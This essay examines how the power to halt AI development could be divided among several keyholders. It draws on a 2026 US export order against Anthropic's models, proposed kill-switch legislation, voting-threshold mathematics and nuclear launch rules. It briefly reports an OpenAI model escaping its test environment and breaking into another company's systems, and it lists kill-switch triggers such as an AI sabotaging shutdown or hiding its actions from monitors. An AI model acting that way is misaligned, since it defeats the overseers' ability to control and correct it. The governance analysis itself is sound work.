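# Dividing the power to stop AI development: multiple keys and shared vetoes as checks on a single actor

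## One actor able to stop AI, and the proposal to divide that power

Many plans for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on someone being able to stop its development. In some of them, a single state, company or agency could make every other developer in the world stop. Critics worry about what else that actor could do with such power. A possible remedy is to divide the power, so that several parties must agree before anyone can use it. Armed forces handle nuclear weapons partly in this way, and cryptographers have built similar rules into software that protects secrets and money. It is much less clear whether the remedy would work for AI.

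Nobody yet has the power to stop AI development as a whole, but the US government used a similar, smaller power in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable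 5* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick relied on export control law. An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. These powers fit the order awkwardly, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The regulation applies only to listed countries, but the order covered every foreigner. A user who sends a prompt and reads the reply also never receives the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its code, so it is doubtful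 that Anthropic was exporting anything. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the authority plausible, and noted that no government official had used export controls on access to an AI model before. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that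 every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but Commerce's case is also hard to assess because Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons.

No other department had to agree with Lutnick either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Commerce can act alone when it sends a letter imposing the licence requirement.

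Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In its letter, the department reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power for testing. Lutnick said the government had spent the interval ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

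The order stopped access to two models but did not stop AI development. Anthropic's other models stayed available, the order did not forbid the company to train new ones, and rival developers carried on. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even that would have stopped only releases, and training would have continued out of public view.

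### Why anyone would want a halting actor

A *halting actor* is a single state, company or agency able to stop AI development by others. In June, Lutnick had at most a small part of this power. The case for having an actor with full power is roughly as follows.

Suppose that sufficiently capable AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One developer's caution does not remove the danger, because a less careful developer may reach the same capability some months later. The danger lasts as long as several groups can build such a system and any of them might get it wrong, a period some researchers call the "acute risk period". Waiting does not end this period, since chips get cheaper and methods spread. It would end if one actor could prevent everyone else from building the dangerous system until someone learns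 to build it safely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for a step drastic enough to stop AI development. His well-known example, which he offers as an illustration and not a plan, is an AI system that destroys the world's advanced AI chips. Less exotic candidates for an actor with this power include a government that dominates the supply of those chips and an international agency with inspectors and the means to enforce their findings.

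Each premise is open to dispute. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that ordinary regulation can keep up with it, has no reason to want an actor able to halt AI. But the remedy creates a further problem for those who accept the premises. A halt with gaps does not end the danger, so the halting actor needs a power that no rival can evade. An actor with that power could stop every other AI programme while continuing its own, and could choose which of its friends to exempt. If advanced AI brings the military and economic strength that its developers expect, the actor would gain a very large power over everyone else by acting on the safety argument.

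### The kindly master

A natural reply is to choose the holder well. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the fullest modern account of why that would not be enough. In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit revived an old idea from Roman and early modern political thought, on which being free means having no master. (The name has nothing to do with the American party.)

Pettit argues that an enslaved person with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave may choose their own work and companions, but only with the master's permission. On the more familiar view, that people are free so long as nobody interferes with them, it is hard to say what freedom this slave lacks.

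*Arbitrary power* is the power to interfere with others at will, without control by the people it affects. *Domination* is subjection to another's arbitrary power, even if the holder never uses that power or uses it kindly. A wise and well-informed decision can still be arbitrary in this sense if the people it affects had no control over it.

The master's good intentions do not answer this complaint, because the slave objects to living at the mercy of the master's will, however kind. Masters can change their minds, or die and leave the estate to a crueller heir, but the objection holds even if the master's kindness is certain to last. The slave still has reason to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offence. Pettit uses this argument against Isaiah Berlin, who treated freedom as the absence of interference. If Berlin were right, slaves could become freer by flattering their master into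 leaving them alone, which Pettit finds absurd.

Interference without domination is also possible. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses to hand it over tonight is interfering, but on terms that the drinker set and can change. A republican can therefore accept a halt on AI, provided that the people subject to it control it.

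The June order makes the idea more concrete. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports his remark and also notes that a week earlier the White House had issued a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. US officials evidently understood the risk of relying on a system that someone else can switch off, yet they then exposed their allies to it. The power can also influence companies without being used again. In June the White House had also set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, and Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of it.

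There were some checks on Lutnick's power. Legion could go to court, and four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote on 18 June to demand the evidence and the criteria for lifting the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who in the administration decides whether access can return. But these checks came after the fact, and foreign users had little part in them. An actor able to stop AI worldwide would affect far more people who have no vote in its country and no standing in its courts.

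### Dividing the keys

An obvious way to keep one party from acting at will is to require the agreement of others. Each party whose consent counts is a *keyholder*, and a decision takes effect only when enough keyholders consent. If Lutnick had needed signatures from three other departments, or from three allied governments, the letter of 12 June could not have gone out on his judgement alone.

Requiring several keys can prevent any one party from acting alone without giving control to the people affected, who may hold none of the keys. Any such scheme must also show that it produces shared control that no party can use arbitrarily, rather than only making the power more cumbersome to use. Whether it does depends partly on which decision the keyholders share. If they must all agree before AI development may proceed, any one of them can stop it, but if they must all agree before anyone may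 halt development, any one of them can block the halt.

### The kill-switch debate of 2026

In the second half of 2026, politicians argued about a narrower version of this problem, which they called the AI "kill switch". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, thought the episode showed a gap in the law. Lieu wrote that the federal government had improvised with a trade instrument whose only options were inaction and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), also cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

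The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, in the hands of companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop the model running, or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

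- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism
- pursuit by the system of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Compared with the June order, this is a real gain in control. The triggers are public, the response must be proportionate, Congress gets a report, and a company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day after a hearing. On a plain reading, Fable's jailbreak might not have qualified, because the definition excludes structured testing and nobody had reported harm.

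Yet the bill gives the power to issue orders to one official. The Secretary must act "in consultation with" the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. A company's first appeal goes back to the same Secretary, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the appeal fails. The company can get an independent review only from a court, either after the appeal fails or by petitioning the court directly. The Secretary would also revise each year which companies and systems the law covers. The bill leaves export control law as it is, so a future Commerce Secretary could still send another letter. The actions listed in the bill do not include stopping a training run.

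The bill was still in committee on 15 September, according to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Competing measures include a Senate bill, another House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). The bill's opponents include the law professor Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who dismissed the idea as policy based on science fiction in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

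The British government declined to create such a power. The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain achieves little if the model remains available elsewhere, or if someone elsewhere builds another. Ministers objected that Britain could not hold an effective halting power, and did not say that such a power would be too dangerous to hold. The same week they declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they were open to narrower security measures. By 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was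 calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

In an October article in the online journal Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained that lawmakers wanted kill switches but left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what, and when. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults favoured pausing AI development. Such a pause would go well beyond what the Lieu–Moran bill would allow the government to order.

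Some researchers think the choice of decision-maker already gets too much attention. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the bluntest method, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial and a global one "almost impossible". These limits also matter for divided keys, because sharing a decision carefully achieves little if nobody can carry it out.

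Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that the control could be built into the hardware. Each data-centre chip would need a message from "the authorities" every minute, and would stop working if none came. Whoever sends the messages could then halt the chips by no longer sending them, without having to order anyone to stop.

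## Permission to start, power to stop, and how many keys to require

Nitzberg's arrangement requires *permission to start*, meaning that AI development stays halted unless enough keyholders allow it. The Lieu–Moran bill creates a limited *power to stop*, under which development continues unless enough keyholders order a halt. With one keyholder, the choice of design matters little, because the same official can halt development by withholding permission or by ordering a halt. With several keyholders, a demand that "everyone must agree" is ambiguous, because a single holdout would keep development halted under the first design and let it continue under the second.

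### Who can halt AI under each design

A *threshold* rule, written k-of-n, requires at least k of n keyholders to consent before something happens. Defeating a decision takes n − k + 1 refusals, which leave only k − 1 keyholders who can consent. Any n − k + 1 keyholders therefore form a *blocking group*. A blocking group has three members under a 3-of-5 rule but only one under a 5-of-5 rule, which gives every keyholder a *veto*.

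Suppose five states share control of AI under a 5-of-5 rule. If all five must consent before AI development can proceed, any one of them can halt it everywhere by refusing, so people who feared a single actor with that power would have five to fear. If all five must instead consent to a halt, no state can impose one alone, but any state can prevent one, including the state whose project caused the alarm.

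| Consents required | Permission to start: fewest states that can halt AI | Power to stop: fewest states that can halt AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If all n keyholders take a side, requiring k permissions to start gives the same result as requiring n − k + 1 orders to stop. If a treaty allowed AI development only with permission from four of five states, any two of them could halt it. So a higher threshold helps whoever is content with the default, rather than spreading power more widely in general. The default is a halt when starting requires permission, and continued development when stopping requires an order.

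### When the keyholders do not agree

With a 3-of-5 threshold, the two designs are equivalent only if all five states answer. Suppose two states want AI development to continue, one wants a halt and two give no answer. Under permission to start, development stays halted because only two states have allowed it, while under the power to stop, it continues because only one state has ordered a halt.

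Silence is likely in practice. A government may be divided or changing leaders, and in a war its officials may be out of reach. It may also be stalling, since a state that likes the default can keep it in place by asking for more time. While the silence lasts, the world loses any benefits of the halted work if permission is needed to start, whereas a possibly dangerous project keeps running if governments only have the power to stop it.

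The United Nations Security Council shows how much states care about the default. The Council can take a substantive decision only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. The same rule applies to undoing a decision. A resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, so any permanent member can keep it in force (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). Galbraith calls this a "reverse veto", a term from an earlier article by David Caron. After the first Gulf war, the United States could use its reverse veto to prevent the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq.

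The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced this problem. Iran would accept limits on its nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions, but the governments most worried about cheating could not be sure that the Council would ever vote to bring the sanctions back. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could therefore notify the Council that it believed another party was in significant breach. The old sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but nobody could veto the return of the sanctions, because it required no resolution.

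France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, despite strong objections from Russia and China. If the Council had needed a new resolution to impose them, either country could have vetoed it. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that the drafters had designed the mechanism to prevent a permanent member's veto.

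An agreement on AI could copy this device in two ways. One state's complaint could start a halt that lasts unless the others vote to lift it, or it could end a halt unless the others vote to keep it. Galbraith breaks such clauses down into three choices: who can trigger them, what they must show, and how long the clause takes to work. Resolution 2231 let any single state in the deal trigger the clause if it believed there had been a significant breach, and the clause took effect after thirty days. Galbraith thinks this gave just enough protection against arbitrary use to be lawful, and that the deal was worth the low threshold, but recommends a higher threshold for most other resolutions.

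A trigger also gives its holder influence even when unused. Galbraith expects holders to use it rarely, because using it is politically damaging, but others will try harder to accommodate a state that could use it. If one state's complaint alone could start a worldwide halt, AI developers elsewhere would have good reason to keep that state happy.

### Beginning, renewing and ending a halt

An agreement that lets three of five states begin a halt must also specify how the halt ends. If the halt has no end date and lifting it requires all five states, any one of them can keep it in place indefinitely. If it expires after ninety days unless all five agree to renew it, any one of them can end it by refusing. Beginning, renewing and ending a halt are separate decisions, and there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit all three.

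In *The Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a scheme of this kind, a "supermajoritarian escalator", for states of emergency after terrorist attacks. A president or prime minister could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then sustain the emergency for two or three months. After that, each renewal would last two months. The first would need 60% of the vote, the second 70%, and all later ones 80%. In a legislature of 100, the number of members needed to end the emergency would fall from 50 to 41, then 31, then 21.

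Ackerman would make emergency powers easy to begin and hard to keep. He notes that Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its creation, under a law that lets a simple majority renew it every year without limit. The Roman republic was stricter. A dictator could serve for at most six months, with no renewal, and the consul who appointed him could not choose himself. About ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none overstayed. The rule against self-appointment gave consuls a reason to resist declaring emergencies they did not believe in. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had no such reason in June, because he both decided that there was an emergency and exercised the power that followed from it.

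The escalator fits AI only in part. Ackerman had in mind brief attacks, after which the public needs reassurance for a few months. The acute risk period for AI could last for years, and the case for a halt might be as strong in the third year as in the first month, even as its drawbacks grow and its supporters tire. With five keyholders, an 80% rule would require four votes to extend the halt, so any two could end it whether or not the danger had passed.

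A halt could also end on a finding rather than a date. Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions on Iran only after the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had verified certain steps. A halt on AI might likewise end when a technical body certifies that developers can build the next systems safely. That body would then hold a key, and it could make the halt permanent by never certifying this.

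A low threshold for starting a halt is risky even if the halt is sure to expire. Ackerman raises the objection that officials who have emergency powers available will use them in middling crises. A state that would lose little by starting a thirty-day halt could start one just before a rival's product launch.

### How easily a group can act

A simple way to compare thresholds is by the share of possible combinations of consenting keyholders that could pass a decision. The sociologist James Coleman proposed this measure of a group's power to act in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). Each of n keyholders may consent or refuse, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. If w of those combinations are large enough to pass the decision, the group's power to act is w/2ⁿ.

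Coleman also defined two measures for individual members, which the economist Dennis Leech (2002) sets out in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*. A member's power to prevent action is the share of successful coalitions that would fail if that member withdrew. The power to initiate action is the share of unsuccessful coalitions that would succeed if that member joined. For five equal keyholders the formulas give:

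| Consents required | Group's power to act | Each member's power to prevent action | Each member's power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 31/32 | 1/31 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 26/32 | 4/26 | 4/6 |
| 3 of 5 | 16/32 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| 4 of 5 | 6/32 | 4/6 | 4/26 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 |

Whether a high power to act is desirable depends on the action. If five states must all agree to halt AI development, only 1 of the 32 possible combinations of votes produces a halt. If they must all agree to let development proceed, 31 of the 32 leave it halted.

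Coleman's examples of a 1-of-n rule include a fire alarm, which anyone can raise, and a stream, which any farmer beside it can pollute. The farmers would probably need a majority vote to clean the stream up. AI development today resembles the stream, since each capable developer can go ahead alone, but a halt would take a collective decision that no institution is set up to make.

The Security Council does badly on this measure. Coleman found that its original voting rule nearly immobilised it and that enlarging it made matters worse. At first a resolution needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If a permanent member's abstention counts as a refusal, only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes would pass a resolution, or 2.8%. Under the present rule the figure is 848 of 32,768, or 2.6%. In practice a permanent member's abstention does not block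 a resolution, so action is easier than these figures suggest. A treaty on AI would need to specify whether a keyholder who neither agrees nor objects blocks the decision.

A veto also limits the state that holds it. When British and American officials were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1943, the Americans wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes. The United States was to have about a third, so it could block any of them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, replied that the rule would restrict American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. The Americans got their supermajorities. Leech calculates that at the 85% now required for special decisions, every measure of every leading member's power is close to zero, except the American power to prevent action, which is total. A state that insists on a veto over halts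 to protect its own AI programme would likewise let every other keyholder block a halt to protect theirs.

Coleman's measure treats every combination of keyholders as equally likely. Leech defends this as describing members' right to vote either way, and Coleman did not intend it to predict how they would vote. In practice, five governments facing the same obvious disaster might agree unanimously in an afternoon, but if two of them are bitter rivals, those two might never agree on anything. The measure also doesn't account for whether the decisions that pass are good.

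### The unilateralist's curse

The number of keys affects how often a group makes mistakes, even if every keyholder is well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth judges that the benefits are larger and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everyone. Since any one nation can act alone, the decision falls to the one with the most favourable estimate, and that estimate is probably too favourable.

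In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, each agent acts wrongly with some probability p. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which gets closer to 1 with every agent added. Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent then acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

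None of this requires anyone to be selfish or biased. In the model, each individual's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If no one can halt AI development, it is subject to the unilateralist's curse, because the group that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. If several states can each halt AI alone, the same problem applies to halts, because the most alarmed state will decide.

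A veto creates the reverse problem. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only the giantess Þökk refuses, and Baldr stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues regard such cases, in which anyone can spoil an initiative, as formally the same problem with the sign reversed. If every state can veto a halt to AI development, the least alarmed state decides whether the halt happens.

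The simplest remedy they suggest is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be possible when the information is dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

Agents can also correct for the curse privately, as sensible bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. A state able to halt AI alone should ask what it would believe if every other state had considered a halt and seen no need for one, because its own decision matters only in those cases. A state with a veto over halts should ask what it would believe if all the others wanted one. The correction can be large. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents does best to act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

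The remaining remedy is for each member to defer to the group's decision, or to one member's, whatever they privately think. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the most extreme estimate would no longer tend to win. Giving a single actor the power to halt works the same way, but everyone then depends on that actor's judgement, including its errors. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle estimate, and in a five-agent simulation it came close to the results of perfect knowledge. Scientists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

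It is less obvious who should have a vote. Giving votes only to parties able to take the step makes for a short and fairly clear list, but it leaves out those who could have developed the ability and chose not to because they thought the step unwise. A council of the leading AI powers would have this flaw, since the states most worried about advanced AI may be the ones that never built it. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. For a halt on AI, however, that nation's participation may matter most.

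The main objection to this deference comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites the concession in support of its title. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. I would add that history contains no example of a step that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to steps that might. But the objection has some force against high thresholds for a halt, because a lone state calling for a halt might, like Ellsberg, be right when most others disagree.

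### Wrongful halts and missed halts

To see how the two kinds of mistake trade off, suppose five keyholders with the power to stop AI judge independently whether to do so. Each favours a halt with probability 0.1 when none is needed and with probability 0.8 when one is. These probabilities are only illustrative.

Under a 1-of-5 rule, a wrongful halt happens unless all five keyholders avoid the mistake, so its probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three must make the mistake. The probability is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² for exactly three, plus 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 for four and 0.1⁵ for all five, or about 0.9% in total. Requiring more keys also makes missed halts more likely. A 5-of-5 rule produces a needed halt only if all five recognise the need, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

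| Orders required to stop AI | Wrongful halts, when none is needed | Missed halts, when one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder deciding alone | 10% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules miss fewer needed halts and cause fewer wrongful ones than a single decision-maker, which is a reason to divide the keys even if every keyholder is honest. The other rules lack this advantage. The 4-of-5 and 5-of-5 rules miss more needed halts than a single keyholder would, and the 1-of-5 rule quadruples the wrongful ones. Requiring unanimous permission to start belongs in the table's 1-of-5 row, because a single refusal is then enough to halt AI.

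The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is and how often a halt is needed. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), the economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for geoengineering, which is so cheap that one frightened state could do it alone. In his model, a supermajority rule based on the unequal harms of the two mistakes achieves the best overall outcome.

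Requiring two of the five keyholders to agree to a halt, instead of three, raises the rate of wrongful halts by 7.3 percentage points and lowers the rate of missed halts by 5.1 points. Suppose a halt is needed in one of every hundred cases the keyholders consider. Then 2-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 if a missed halt is at least 140 times as bad as a wrongful one. The 1-of-5 rule becomes best when a missed halt is about 5,100 times as bad. Unanimity is best only if a wrongful halt is more than nine times as bad as a missed one.

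People who think a missed halt could lead to human extinction will not find 5,100 a large number, and on these assumptions they should be willing to let any one state halt AI. Those who think the danger is exaggerated will say that halts are needed less often than one time in a hundred. Much of the disagreement about thresholds is therefore about the size of the risk, which no voting rule can settle.

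The calculation also assumes that key holders act in good faith and err only by honest mistake, with probability 0.1. But a 1-of-5 rule would let a state halt a rival's work for its own advantage whenever it liked. Anyone who expects such abuse has a reason to choose a higher threshold than the error rates alone would support.

The chance of a wrongful halt also grows when the keyholders decide repeatedly. If they reconsider every quarter, with fresh and independent judgements each time, and no halt is ever needed, the 1-of-5 rule has an 88% chance of producing at least one wrongful halt within a year. The 3-of-5 rule has about a 16% chance of producing one within five years. Such mistakes do less harm if halts expire quickly.

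### When the keyholders make the same mistake

The table depends heavily on the assumption that keyholders make errors independently of one another. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about majority voting, which corrects for bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. AI keyholders' errors would often be related, because few organisations can test the most capable models and governments would tend to rely on the same results.

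Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five keyholders adopt the conclusion of a single report, which is as reliable as one keyholder. Under the 5-of-5 rule, the rate of wrongful halts then rises about a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the chance of a shared report is 30%, the rate is 3%. Low thresholds lose their protection against missed halts in the same way. Under the 1-of-5 rule, a 30% chance of a shared report raises the rate of missed halts from 0.03% to 6%. If the keyholders always rely on the same report, every threshold gives 10% wrongful halts and 20% missed ones, the same as a single keyholder. Signatures from three more departments on Lutnick's June letter would have added little protection if all the departments had relied on Amazon's account of the jailbreak.

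Five inspectors who visit five laboratories and then compare notes will usually judge better than any of them could alone. But five officials who all read the same inspector's notes don't provide the protection of five separate checks.

Keyholders may also defer to each other deliberately. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that a unanimity rule can lead jurors to vote against their true beliefs, as Ben-Yashar (2024) reports in *Flexibility in committee size*. Deferring can be rational. Suppose a keyholder under the 5-of-5 rule has evidence against a halt. Its vote matters only if the other four favour one. With the error rates above, each honest vote for a halt is eight times as likely when a halt is needed as when it is not. Four such votes multiply the odds that a halt is needed by 4,096, and the keyholder's own contrary evidence reduces this to about 910. Even if it initially saw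 only a 1% chance that a halt was needed, it should now be about 90% confident, and so should sign. But if all five keyholders reason like this, they may all sign without any of them having seen good evidence for a halt, so their unanimity is very weak evidence that one is needed.

Pressure has a more direct effect. Suppose states B and C depend on state A for their defence and always vote as A does. A then controls the outcome under the 3-of-5 rule, because its side has the three votes needed for a halt and the other two states cannot reach three alone. The rates of wrongful and missed halts return to 10% and 20%. Under a 4-of-5 rule, A also needs the vote of one of the two independent states, which lowers wrongful halts to 1.9% but raises missed halts to 23%.

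## Nuclear two-person rules and coded locks

The launch procedure for American nuclear missiles is probably the best-known example of divided keys. Several officers must act together to launch, but the armed forces choose and train them to carry out one person's orders. The officers therefore share control over carrying out a launch order, but not over the decision to give one. Their position is similar to that of a keyholder who always votes with a more powerful one, and so holds a key in name only.

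Under a *two-person rule*, no one may perform a dangerous task alone. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is America's land-based long-range nuclear missile. A squadron has fifty of them and five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two officers. A launch goes roughly as follows, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*:

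1. The president contacts a military command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and confirms their identity with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit".
2. Staff there turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it can take as little as a minute.
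3. In each launch centre, the two officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of them. Inside are sealed authenticators, which are cards bearing secret codes. Both officers must agree that these match the codes in the message.
4. The officers enter the war plan and the unlock codes, and each takes a launch key.
5. At the set time they turn their keys together. In a Minuteman centre that is now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart, so that one person could not turn both.
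6. The two turned keys count as one vote. A second vote must come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

The missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them.

Each crew therefore follows a 2-of-2 rule and the squadron follows a 2-of-5 rule, so four officers in two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four officers could block it if each belonged to a different crew, because that would leave only one crew able to vote for launch. Even then, the missiles might still be launched, because the Air Force also has aircraft that can launch them when the crews on the ground cannot or will not.

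### How one crew can stop another

The crews also watch each other. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required a crew to start sending an "inhibit" command at once if it saw signs of a launch command but had no genuine order. A timer delayed any launch that only one crew had voted for, to give the other crews time to do this. The minimum delay was thirty minutes on some missile systems and six hours on another.

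*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes an officer who says that one crew can't launch by themselves. The six-hour timer on a lone vote suggests that in 1996 this was true only as long as another crew was watching, since there would be no reason to delay a vote that could never take effect. The designers presumably wanted a single surviving centre to be able to retaliate after an attack had destroyed the others. A lone vote thus took effect after a delay unless others acted to stop it, rather like a complaint under Resolution 2231, the UN's Iran agreement.

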